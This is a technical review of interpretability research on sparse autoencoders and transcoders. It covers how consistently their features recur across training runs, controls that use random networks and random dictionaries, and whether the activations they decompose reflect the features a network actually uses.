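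In one version, every direction was equally common. In the other, the most common directions appeared in about 6% of inputs and the rarest in about 3 per million.

| SAE type | Directions recovered, equal frequencies | Directions recovered, uneven frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

Matryoshka SAEs nest small dictionaries inside larger ones. With equal frequencies, the three unsuccessful types explained about 67% of the variance, although BatchTopK had a close match for only 3 of the 3,200 directions. With uneven frequencies, all four types explained about 71%. Explained variance therefore did not show which SAE had recovered more of the directions.

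Any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are linearly independent, so the condition on 2s directions holds for up to 50 active concepts, well above the 20 in a typical input. The data therefore determined the directions in principle, and TopK's near-perfect result with equal frequencies confirms that a search could find them. So the other three types failed because of how they searched. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its fixed number of active latents allows fewer alternative solutions.

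In the uneven version, which is closer to real text, every type of SAE recovered mainly the most common directions. A rare concept contributes so little to the total error that an SAE can reduce its loss more by reconstructing common ones better. In the other half of the study, which used real language models, the researchers compared trained SAEs with versions whose dictionaries or encoders stayed random.

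### What recurs from run to run

On real activations, researchers can only check whether different runs agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder weights and once by dictionary directions. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

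In an SAE with 131,000 latents for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs, compared with 42% in a smaller SAE for Pythia 160M. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in no other run. Many of these had convincing descriptions. One, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.87. Its closest match in a second run responded to fragments of longer words, so anyone who had trained only the second SAE would have missed it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses.

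Agreement fell with dictionary size and rose with training time. It was also higher among SAEs with the original sparsity penalty than among TopK SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found the same difference between the two types in GPT-2, but the more stable type also reconstructed the activations less accurately.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, enough to estimate how often each latent recurs across runs. About 52% of latents had a close match in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% had one in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only dictionary directions. The recurring latents were active more often and tended to respond to phrases or grammatical roles, while the others more often responded to word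 fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

The latents that didn't recur pointed in different directions from run to run but spanned much the same space, so they were not simply noise. This resembles the Gaussian problem, where the data determine a plane but not the axes within it. To show that this could be the cause, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data with 80 ordinary directions in 32 dimensions and another 20 that all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while directions found in the plane recurred only about 25% of the time. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the condition for unique codes fails there.

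Too little data can also cause disagreement. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, 2% of latents closely matched the reference, and after 50 million, 29% did, although reconstruction was already close to the reference. They also prove that two runs with the same objective must agree in the limit of unlimited data if the data identify the features and training finds the best solution. If two runs disagree, either one of these conditions has failed or there is still too little data, but the disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which. In GPT-2, more data helped only up to a point, and Gerasimov and colleagues still found about 8% of latents unstable after 10 billion tokens.

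Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) interpret the differences more optimistically in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few atomic features from one large dictionary, and prove that a smaller dictionary should still recover the most common of them, provided its sparsity is suitable and no two features always occur together. By analogy, one word for "tree beside a pavement" would save space in a very small vocabulary, but it would be awkward for describing a tree on its own. Separate words become more useful as the vocabulary grows.

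The theory predicts that many directions in a small SAE will reappear in every larger one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested this on the final outputs of two text-embedding models, with SAEs of up to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions, compared with a median of 1% for PCA.

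Feature splitting also reversed in some cases. A latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then improved again at the largest sizes. This drop in accuracy disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest ones, so an overly strict limit on active latents may explain part of the splitting that earlier studies attributed to dictionary size. These results are consistent with a common core of features, but the unmatched directions could be mixtures, rare features or artefacts of training.

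### Solving for each code separately

*Beyond SAEs* proposes that the encoder itself causes much of the disagreement. An SAE has to compute every code in a single step, and errors in the codes then distort the dictionary as it learns. Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), the method in that October 2026 paper, has no encoder. It alternates between three operations:

1. With the dictionary fixed, it searches for the non-negative code that minimises ½‖x − Gc − b‖² + λ‖c‖₁ for each activation vector, where b is an offset.
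2. It keeps the latents that this search selected and recalculates their strengths without the sparsity penalty, which would otherwise make them too small.
3. With the codes fixed, it adjusts the directions to reduce the reconstruction error. An extra penalty pushes apart very similar directions that are active on the same input.

The SAE section's example of three directions in a plane shows what the first operation contributes. When the first two concepts both had strength 1, a one-step encoder estimated each at 0.5. A simplified version of ConSDL's search, without the penalty, would subtract this first estimate from the activation vector and project what remained onto the same directions. This would add 0.25 to each estimate, giving 0.75. The next round would give 0.875, and further rounds would bring the estimates closer to the correct value of 1.

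The researchers tested ConSDL on artificial activations with 768 dimensions and about 60 active directions per input. The 16 settings combined four dictionary sizes, from 3,072 to 12,288 directions, with four levels of imbalance between common and rare directions. ConSDL recovered both the directions and the codes almost perfectly in every setting. The existing SAEs did well when the dictionary was small and the directions were equally frequent, but did worse as the dictionary grew or the frequencies became less equal. Even with equal frequencies, the average similarity between TopK's directions and the true ones fell from 0.98 for the smallest dictionary to 0.18 for the largest. TopK's success on Korznikov and colleagues' data therefore doesn't extend to every problem with equal frequencies.

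Solving for better codes did not fix a bad dictionary. The researchers took an SAE trained with the original sparsity penalty, kept its dictionary fixed, and solved for the codes again. In the smallest setting, this raised the correlation with the true codes from 0.83 to 0.98. For a TopK SAE in the largest setting, the correlation stayed at 0.02 because the dictionary's directions were already wrong. The solver has to be part of training to improve the dictionary.

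On real activations from two image models and two small language models, ConSDL's directions had an average similarity of 0.84 between runs, and its codes had an average correlation of 0.78. These are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages for six SAE designs, and 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best of the six on each measure. The improvement is larger for codes than for directions, where an existing method was already about as good.

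A consistency score can also be misleading if a dictionary contains many copies of the same direction. ConSDL scored higher on consistency for the image model CLIP without the penalty on similar directions, but 5,564 of its 12,288 directions were duplicates, compared with about one when the penalty was used. ConSDL takes more computation to train than an SAE, and the researchers haven't tested it on models with billions of parameters.

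### Agreement between runs and use by the network

In the artificial data, methods whose runs agreed more also came closer to the true directions (correlation 0.90) and codes (0.99). Agreement between runs is therefore a reasonable indicator of accuracy when the true answer is unknown, though the ConSDL paper acknowledges that it doesn't establish recovery by itself. The artificial activations were sparse sums of fixed directions, which may not be true of a language model's activations.

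A method can also make the same mistake every time. PCA normally returns the same directions from the same table, so in the fur and grass example it would return the same wrong ones in every run. If two concepts always occur together in the training text, training favors merging them in every SAE. Chanin and colleagues found another shared error, absorption, in every SAE they examined.

Disagreement between SAEs is easier to interpret than agreement, but it doesn't always mean that one of them is wrong. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs imply different mechanisms, they can't both be correct. That holds if each SAE is meant to be complete. But two dictionaries that are too small could contain different parts of the same larger set of concepts, which would explain why so many of the latents that Paulo and Belrose found in only one run were easy to interpret.

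Even if the activations determine a single dictionary and every run finds it, that dictionary may not match the features the network uses. If only the weights after the layer change, the activations stay the same, so any method that uses only the activations gives the same answer. But the network may now use different features. In the layer with fur on one unit and grass on the other, the original later layers might use fur alone, while the new ones use only the difference between grass and fur. A search for sparse concepts would return fur and grass in both cases.

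Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether recurring latents affect GPT-2's predictions by removing latents from the SAE's reconstruction and running the later layers on the result. Removing latents that recur in nearly every run worsened predictions much more than removing four times as many that rarely recur. The team removed more of the rarely recurring latents because these are active less often.

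## Tests on random networks and random dictionaries

Most evidence for SAEs is less direct than Gerasimov and colleagues' removal test. Researchers report that the latents have convincing descriptions or rebuild the activations well, and infer that the SAE has found concepts the network learned. As a control, they can apply the same method to a network that has learned nothing. If it scores just as well, a high score isn't evidence of learning.

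One control gives the network random weights, to test whether the concepts came from its training. The other keeps the trained network but gives the SAE random directions, to test whether the SAE needed to learn anything about the network. In both cases, the evidence is how much better the trained version does than the control. If they do equally well, the two sets of latents may still differ, because the test may be too easy to reveal the difference.

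### Language models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used the first kind of control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of five versions:

| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised | Every weight, with the same mean and variance as in the trained weight matrix |
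| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | The same, except for the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back |
| Step 0 | Every weight, as published from before training began |
| Noise control | The input vectors, in an otherwise trained model |

The noise control feeds the model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token. The activations then have no connection to the text, so no description based on the text should predict them.

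Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and took the fuzzing test on its own descriptions. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Explained variance was also much closer between the trained and randomised versions than between either and the noise control. The randomised versions scored relatively low in the smallest models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, which weakens the case for relying on the score in large models.

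Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how closely each latent was tied to particular tokens. They used the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activity, across its top examples, that falls on token t. With logarithms to base 2, a latent that responds only to "span" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the randomised versions it tended to be lower and didn't rise with depth, so their latents still responded to one or a few tokens even in late layers.

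The interpretability score didn't reflect this difference because "the word 'span'" is an easy description to write and to make predictions from. But entropy can't replace the score, because the noise control had high entropy in every layer. Activity unrelated to the text also spreads over many tokens. A latent is more likely to represent something abstract if it has both high entropy and a description that predicts its activity well.

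### How structure survives random weights

It may seem odd that a random network has any latents worth describing. Suppose that the input vectors are sparse sums of fixed directions, plus a little noise:

x = Dz + ε

Here D holds the directions and z their strengths. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

z stays the same even though the directions have changed. For example, a matrix that turns (a, b) into (a + b, b) changes the three directions from the SAE section, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), into (1, 0), (0.37, 0.87) and (−1.37, −0.87). The star is now lopsided, but it still has three arms, and each arm contains the same inputs as before. A description therefore fits each new latent as well as it fitted the corresponding old one.

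Text has this kind of sparsity because each word is absent from most positions. Even a random embedding table gives "cat" the same vector each time, and the residual stream carries that vector forward. The noise control removes this consistency, which would explain why its scores were near chance.

Real networks also have nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial sparse data and Gaussian noise through a small random network with ReLU. Before this step, SAEs could rebuild the sparse data with much sparser codes than the noise required. Afterwards the difference was small, which suggests that a random network gives its outputs some sparse structure whatever the input. The researchers leave open whether random transformers mainly preserve structure from the text or create it.

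An SAE trained on a random network may therefore capture something real, such as which word is at the current position, but it would be a mistake to attribute this to the network's training. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score doesn't establish that SAEs learn more from trained models than from random ones, though they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing more.

### Dictionaries with random directions

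Korznikov and colleagues used the second kind of control. They worked mainly with a middle layer of the trained language model Gemma 2 2B, where their SAEs had 73,728 latents, and compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted ones:

- The *frozen decoder* keeps the dictionary's directions at their random starting values, while the encoder learns.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction move, but only as long as its cosine similarity with its random start is at least 0.8. The encoder again learns freely.
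- The *frozen encoder* keeps the encoder's weights random. It learns only the activation thresholds and the dictionary.

They tested reconstruction, automated interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing works like Kantamneni and colleagues' SAE probes, but uses only the single latent that best indicates a concept, such as a person's profession. For causal editing, they replaced some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", trying to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving the others unchanged.

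The headline result is that the baselines nearly match trained SAEs, with 0.79 against 0.85 for reconstruction, 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. These figures don't all belong to the same baseline. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the other three from the soft-frozen decoder. Apart from interpretability, the full results for one SAE design (BatchTopK) were:

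| Test | Trained SAE | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

No baseline came close to the trained SAEs on all three of reconstruction, probing and editing. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, although many of the gaps are smaller than one would expect between a dictionary of real concepts and a random one.

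Some of the smallest gaps are within the noise of the tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeatedly evaluated one SAE trained on the same layer of Gemma and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to indicate a reliable difference. The threshold was 0.016 for interpretability and 0.035 for probing with one latent. By this standard, the interpretability gap of 0.03 is probably real, but a probing gap of the same size could be chance. The editing scores of the trained SAEs varied by about 0.05 between training runs, so the difference between 0.73 and 0.72 is within the noise.

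### How random the baselines are

Each baseline randomises only part of the SAE, and not always the part that a test depends on. The interpretability and probing tests depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. Both decoder baselines let the encoder train freely, so the scores of 0.87 and 0.69 come from learned patterns of activity.

The frozen encoder is a better control for these two tests, and it did worse. Its probing score was 0.64, and only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, though that is still surprisingly many for an encoder with random weights. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will also match a labelled concept by chance, which inflates probing scores.

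The frozen decoder's directions contained some information about the real activations. Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a distribution with the same covariance as those activations, so the decoder's directions pointed more often along those in which the layer varies most. When the researchers drew directions uniformly instead, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43 and the probing score from 0.69 to 0.67.

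The soft-frozen decoder needs the most care, because three of the four headline scores depend on it. A direction of length 1 that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start r can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is a direction perpendicular to r, also of length 1. The lengths work out because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can choose u, so up to 0.6 of the direction's length can be learned.

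This is a lot in a layer with 2,304 dimensions, where a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given concept, and the best of 73,728 random directions would reach about 0.09. If training points u at the concept, the latent's cosine with the concept rises to about 0.6. The sum of several latents can be even closer to the concept. If four equally active latents learn the same u, their learned parts add up to 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. Their random parts are nearly perpendicular to one another, so they add up to only about 0.8 × √4 = 1.6. The sum has a cosine of 2.4/√(2.4² + 1.6²) = 0.83 with the concept.

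Korznikov and colleagues interpret this baseline differently. They calculate that the chance of any of the random directions being able to turn far enough to point at a given concept is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and infer that the SAE must succeed through tiny adjustments to those directions. But this calculation is about pointing exactly at the concept, and doesn't rule out a latent having a cosine of 0.6 with it. The adjustments also need not be tiny, since the limit allows each direction to turn by 37 degrees.

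They also tried stricter limits. The table adds the length of the largest learned part that each limit allows, and uses the frozen decoder with uniformly drawn directions as the last step:

| Minimum cosine with random start | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
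| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Removing the last 0.31 lowers explained variance and the editing score far more than any earlier step, so even a small learned part contributes a lot. The probing score hardly changes, as expected, because probing depends on the encoder. The soft-frozen results are therefore weak evidence that random directions are good enough. They better support the researchers' broader complaint. An SAE can get nearly the full editing score while its individual directions are still mostly random, so a good score doesn't establish that any single direction is close to the concept in its description.

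The near-ties in causal editing on the other two layers are weaker evidence than they seem, because the trained SAEs barely edited anything there, which left little for a random dictionary to match. The trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53, and the baselines scored 0.48 to 0.52. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, the average of 0 for the chosen fact and 1 for the others. One baseline on Llama failed to learn and explained none of the variance, yet it scored 0.485.

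### Tests that do separate trained from random

A control on board-game models gave a very different result from the one on Pythia. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on two small transformers, one that predicts chess moves and one that predicts Othello moves. The transformers take only lists of moves as input, but the researchers can calculate the true board position at every point. They could therefore check the latents against properties of the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", without needing descriptions of the latents.

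Coverage measures how well the best single latent detects each property, averaged over all properties. Board reconstruction measures how well latents jointly recover the position, using only those that are right at least 95% of the time when active. A perfect score is 1 for both.

| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: board | Othello: coverage | Othello: board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
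| SAE, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Labelled probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs found much less than the probes, but far more in the trained networks than in the random ones, probably because working out which piece is on f3 requires following the earlier moves. A random network can preserve the identity of the latest move, but it has not been trained to keep track of the board.

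Heap and colleagues respond that board games differ greatly from language. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and closely tied to a concept, so sparse structure in text already matches meaning to some extent. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, isn't necessarily rare. Their argument is plausible, but the two studies also used different tests, so the type of data may not be the whole explanation. Applying both kinds of test to the same models would help settle this.

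The other apparent exception is Bricken and colleagues' one-layer language model. They made a random version by shuffling the entries in each weight matrix. Many of the random model's latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the rest. Automated interpretability scores distinguished the trained and random models well. Heap and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results, since they also found a clearer gap between trained and random models when the models were small. The single-token latents also fit Heap and colleagues' entropy measurements.

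Later work on image models suggests that better tests are possible if researchers have labels. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained one on activations from CLIP and DINOv2. In the main comparison, on CLIP, the trained and untrained SAEs scored almost the same on a common measure of how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. The untrained SAE scored higher on a measure of how well the code preserves which images are close together.

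Two tests did work. In one, the researchers matched small sets of latents to human labels for the images. Larger dictionaries match more labels by chance, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained SAE when comparing dictionaries of different sizes. In the other test, they used an image generator to change one property of a picture, such as a bird's breast from plain to spotted. This should switch on the latents for "spotted" and switch off those for "plain". Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on this test.

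The edited images also showed a weakness in the matching test. With TopK SAEs on bird pictures, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. Some of the extra matches probably reflected properties that tend to occur alongside the labelled property, rather than the labelled property itself.

Chanin used training time as another kind of control. On two of the six measures in a standard set of SAE tests, an SAE could score worse after more training. The automated interpretability score was fairly repeatable, but Chanin couldn't check it against artificial data with known features, because those features have no meaning for a language model to describe.

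Researchers still use the score as evidence. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) applies it to the neurons of a language model built for sparse activity and compares the result with guessing, which scores 0.5, and with three dense models, which score from 0.565 to 0.667. One dense model has the same width as the sparse model, so it is a good control for the claim that sparsity makes neurons easier to describe. Testing whether the described concepts came from training would require an untrained copy of the sparse model.

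## Structure in the activations that the network does not use

The activations of a trained network, like those of a random one, contain patterns that come from the inputs. They also contain by-products of the network's calculations, and later layers may ignore much of both. Chughtai and Bushnaq (Apollo Research, 2025) argued that this undermines any method that decomposes one layer in isolation, whether by PCA, SAEs or single neurons, because such methods are likely to find features of the activations instead of features of the model.

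Features of the activations are whatever gives the shortest description of a layer's statistics. Features of the model are the ones that make a diagram of the whole network's calculation as simple as possible, with few connections between features. The argument rests on two premises: that some of the structure in a layer's activations doesn't matter to the network's calculations, and that some of the structure of those calculations doesn't show up in any single layer. If both are true, searching within one layer can't reveal which patterns matter, however much data is available.

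### Four examples

A search through a network's activations can find structure that comes from the data and that the network does not use. For example, suppose a network adds two numbers, x and y, and y equals x² in all of its data. The search would find a curve in the activations, but the network does not use the relationship between x and y. It gives 5 for the point (2, 3), which is off the curve, by the same addition that gives 6 for (2, 4), which is on it. Real data contain far more relationships of this kind than a network of limited size can learn to use. The circle that the days of the week form in GPT-2's activations may be an example, since the model can hardly do weekday arithmetic.

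Even when the network uses a curve, it may divide the curve differently from an SAE. An SAE with 500 latents might cut a curve in ten dimensions into 500 short segments, while the later layers read it through only 100 directions. Those directions could divide most of the curve more coarsely than the SAE does, but divide a few stretches that matter to the calculation much more finely. The curve's shape does not show where those stretches are.

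The third example resembles Lewis Smith's coloured shapes, but has only four kinds of object: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. Suppose that "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" each have a direction of length 1, all perpendicular, and that the vector for a red square is the sum of "red" and "square". Two dictionaries with four latents each can rebuild every object exactly:

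| Dictionary | Latents active on a red square | Sum of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate colours and shapes | "Red" and "square", each at 1 | 2 |
| Combinations | "Red square", at √2 | 1.41 |

The combined dictionary needs one active latent per object instead of two, and its lat-activation values have a smaller sum. An SAE will therefore learn it whether the penalty is on the number of active latents or on the sum of their activations. But the later layers could use either the separate attributes or their combinations. Let r and s be the directions for "red" and "square", and x the activation vector. A later unit that calculates r · x gives 1 for both red objects and 0 for both blue ones, so it depends only on colour. A unit that calculates ReLU(r · x + s · x − 1) gives 1 for a red square and 0 for the other three objects. As with fur and grass, the activations are the same either way, so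 the SAE learns the same four combinations.

Sparsity doesn't always favour combinations. Representing ten colours and ten shapes would take 100 latents for the combinations but only 20 for the separate properties, so a small dictionary couldn't hold all the combinations. Chughtai and Bushnaq agree that a well-tuned SAE would sometimes learn the separate properties, but argue that the sparser description need not be the one the network uses.

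The last example is a by-product of calculation. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe a layer of ten ReLU units whose outputs add up to an approximation of x². Three units are enough to show the problem:

y = ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x − 1) + 2 ReLU(x − 2)

| x | Activations | Output y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 0) | 4 |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1) | 9 |

The output depends only on how far the activations extend along (1, 2, 2), so moving them in a perpendicular direction, such as (0, 1, −1), does not change it. PCA on these four rows gives a first direction of about (0.78, 0.57, 0.26), which explains 95% of the variance but is 36 degrees away from (1, 2, 2).

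If there were only one output, you could find the right direction from the weights. Chughtai and Bushnaq therefore imagine a layer of 40,000 neurons that calculates 80,000 such functions, using ten neurons for each. Each function has its own ten-dimensional space, which overlaps with the others and may contain only one direction that the later layers use. The unused directions would still respond to inputs related to the function, so a person looking at the inputs that activate them most might find them meaningful.

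### Objections to the argument

Several readers replied that researchers can test whether the network uses a feature by changing it and watching the output, as they do when they steer with SAE latents. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that this gives some evidence, but the test requires the later layers, which supports their claim that one layer's activations aren't enough. The test is also poor at telling correct directions from incorrect ones. In the x² example, pushing the activations a distance of 1 along PCA's direction raises the output by 2.4, compared with 3 along the correct direction, so a researcher who didn't know the correct direction would probably count the PCA result as a success.

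Another reader argued that it hardly matters whether an SAE finds "red square" or "red" and "square", because a person learns that the layer represents colour and shape either way. Adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" on later features would also recover the effect of "red". Chughtai and Bushnaq answered that the same argument would justify using single neurons as the features. Neurons describe the activations without error, and the right features are always some combination of them, but the purpose of a decomposition is to work out which combination.

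That answer is less convincing if the aim is to find concepts people recognise, since "red square" means something to a person and an arbitrary neuron often doesn't. It is more convincing if the aim is to edit the network, because removing a "red square" latent to hide the square would also remove the colour.

All information has to pass through the residual stream, so it contains everything the later layers need, which is an argument for starting there. But the needed information sits alongside everything the network ignores. Chughtai and Bushnaq conclude that a good decomposition very probably needs information about how the network calculates, though they don't regard their argument as proof that an approach based on activations alone must fail.

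### Interventions that succeed for the wrong reason

Even a test on the output can give a false result. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, studied activation patching, in which researchers run a network on one input while replacing some of its activations with those from another. To patch along a single direction v of length 1, they use

b′ = b + (a · v − b · v)v

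where b is the activation vector for the current input and a is the one for the other input. The new vector extends as far along v as a does, and is otherwise unchanged.

An invented layer with two units shows how patching along a direction can mislead. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0) be the layer's activations on two inputs, and let v = (0.71, 0.71) be the direction. Unit 1 differs between the inputs, but the later layers ignore it. Unit 2 controls the output, but it is 0 on both inputs. The projections of a and b onto v are 0.71 and −0.71, so replacing b's projection with a's adds 1.41v, or (1, 1), and b becomes (0, 1). Unit 2 is now active and the output changes, although neither input activates that unit. Because v mixes the two units, patching along it turns a difference in unit 1 into a change in unit 2. Replacing the whole of b with a would give (1, 0) and leave the output unchanged,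 which reveals the mistake.

Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences by naming the person who receives something. For example, if Mary and John go to a store and John hands over some milk, the right answer is Mary. They patched (swapped) activations between sentences that differed only in which name came first, and learned a direction by maximising the effect of patching on the answer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100% the preference disappears, and above that it reverses on average. The MLP is the block of neurons within a transformer layer.

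| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | −8% | 124% |
| Learned direction | 47% | 141% |
| The same direction, without the part that the next weights ignore | 14% | 128% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that could not influence the output by itself eliminated most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. The MLP contained an effective direction even after its weights were replaced with random ones.

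The same thing happened in the larger GPT-2 XL with facts such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Patching along learned directions in an MLP often changed the model's answer, while patching the whole MLP had almost no effect. Makelov and colleagues also showed that each such patch corresponds to a small edit of the weights. This may explain why researchers can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

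*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that Makelov et al.'s definition of an illusion is too broad, because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. It attributes the observed cases to how they trained and evaluated the directions. The dispute is partly about the word "illusion", and the comparison with patching the whole MLP is useful whatever one calls the result. The risk is greatest when a researcher optimises a direction for its effect. SAE training doesn't do this, although an SAE latent could still combine an ignored part with a dormant one.

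An intervention can also fail when the direction is correct. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examines SAEs on a toy model whose true features are known. A latent can point in exactly the right direction, but removing it does nothing if the encoder doesn't activate it when the feature is present. The usual matching score also rates a direction and its opposite equally, although steering along the opposite direction pushes the output the wrong way.

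### Transcoders

Gradients use information from later layers more directly. In the x² example, the gradient of the output with respect to the activations is (1, 2, 2) for every input, which is the direction the network uses. Real networks have many outputs, and the gradient changes with the input, so researchers also have to find a pattern in the gradients. One researcher reported that searching for a sparse pattern in gradient-based measures was difficult and very sensitive to the settings.

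Transcoders are sparse dictionaries that avoid this by predicting the output of part of a network, usually an MLP, from that part's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the vector it receives. In the x² example, a transcoder would have to predict y, so it wouldn't need to reproduce variation in the three units that doesn't affect y.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained both on the same language models and data. They also added a skip connection, a matrix that passes the input straight to the output without going through the sparse latents:

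f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

The table compares SAEs and skip transcoders with 32 active latents. The fuzzing score measures how well the descriptions match the latents, and the loss increase measures how much worse the language model predicts text when the SAE's or transcoder's output replaces the model's own.

| Language model | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
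|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

Without the skip connection, a transcoder on Pythia-160M scored almost as well on fuzzing, at 85.4%, but increased the loss by 1.23%. The improvement in prediction therefore came from the skip connection, a matrix that nobody has interpreted yet. Transcoders performed about the same as SAEs on absorption and sparse probing.

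Transcoders can also make the "red square" mistake. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained one on a network that takes the absolute value of each number xᵢ in a list. The ideal solution has two latents for each position, ReLU(xᵢ) and ReLU(−xᵢ), and the transcoder found it easily. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the data. The transcoder learned a latent specifically for p, which replaced three active latents with one, even though the network does not treat p specially.

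Slightly changing the input reveals the difference. Suppose the latent outputs p × ReLU(p · x − 2). At x = p it gives ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, so the output is p, which is correct. If the first number in x then rises from 1 to 1.1, the real network's first three outputs become (1.1, 1, 1), but the transcoder's become (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). The Jacobian is the table of such effects from every input to every output.

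Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the network's, and the latent for p disappeared, although some other latents were still slightly off. He doesn't expect a perfect match in a real model, because superposition would add small effects that a clean description should leave out. In one respect he worries more about transcoders than SAEs, because a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output by a method the layer doesn't use, and then behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. An SAE that describes the activations accurately won't mislead anyone about what they contain.

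The match is poor on real models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the two Jacobians, measured mainly in the language model Gemma 3 4B. Latents that closely correspond to single neurons account for nearly all of this similarity, while the other latents alone reach only about 0.05. If this holds widely, the parts of a transcoder that best reflect the layer's calculation are mostly ones a researcher could have found by looking at neurons.

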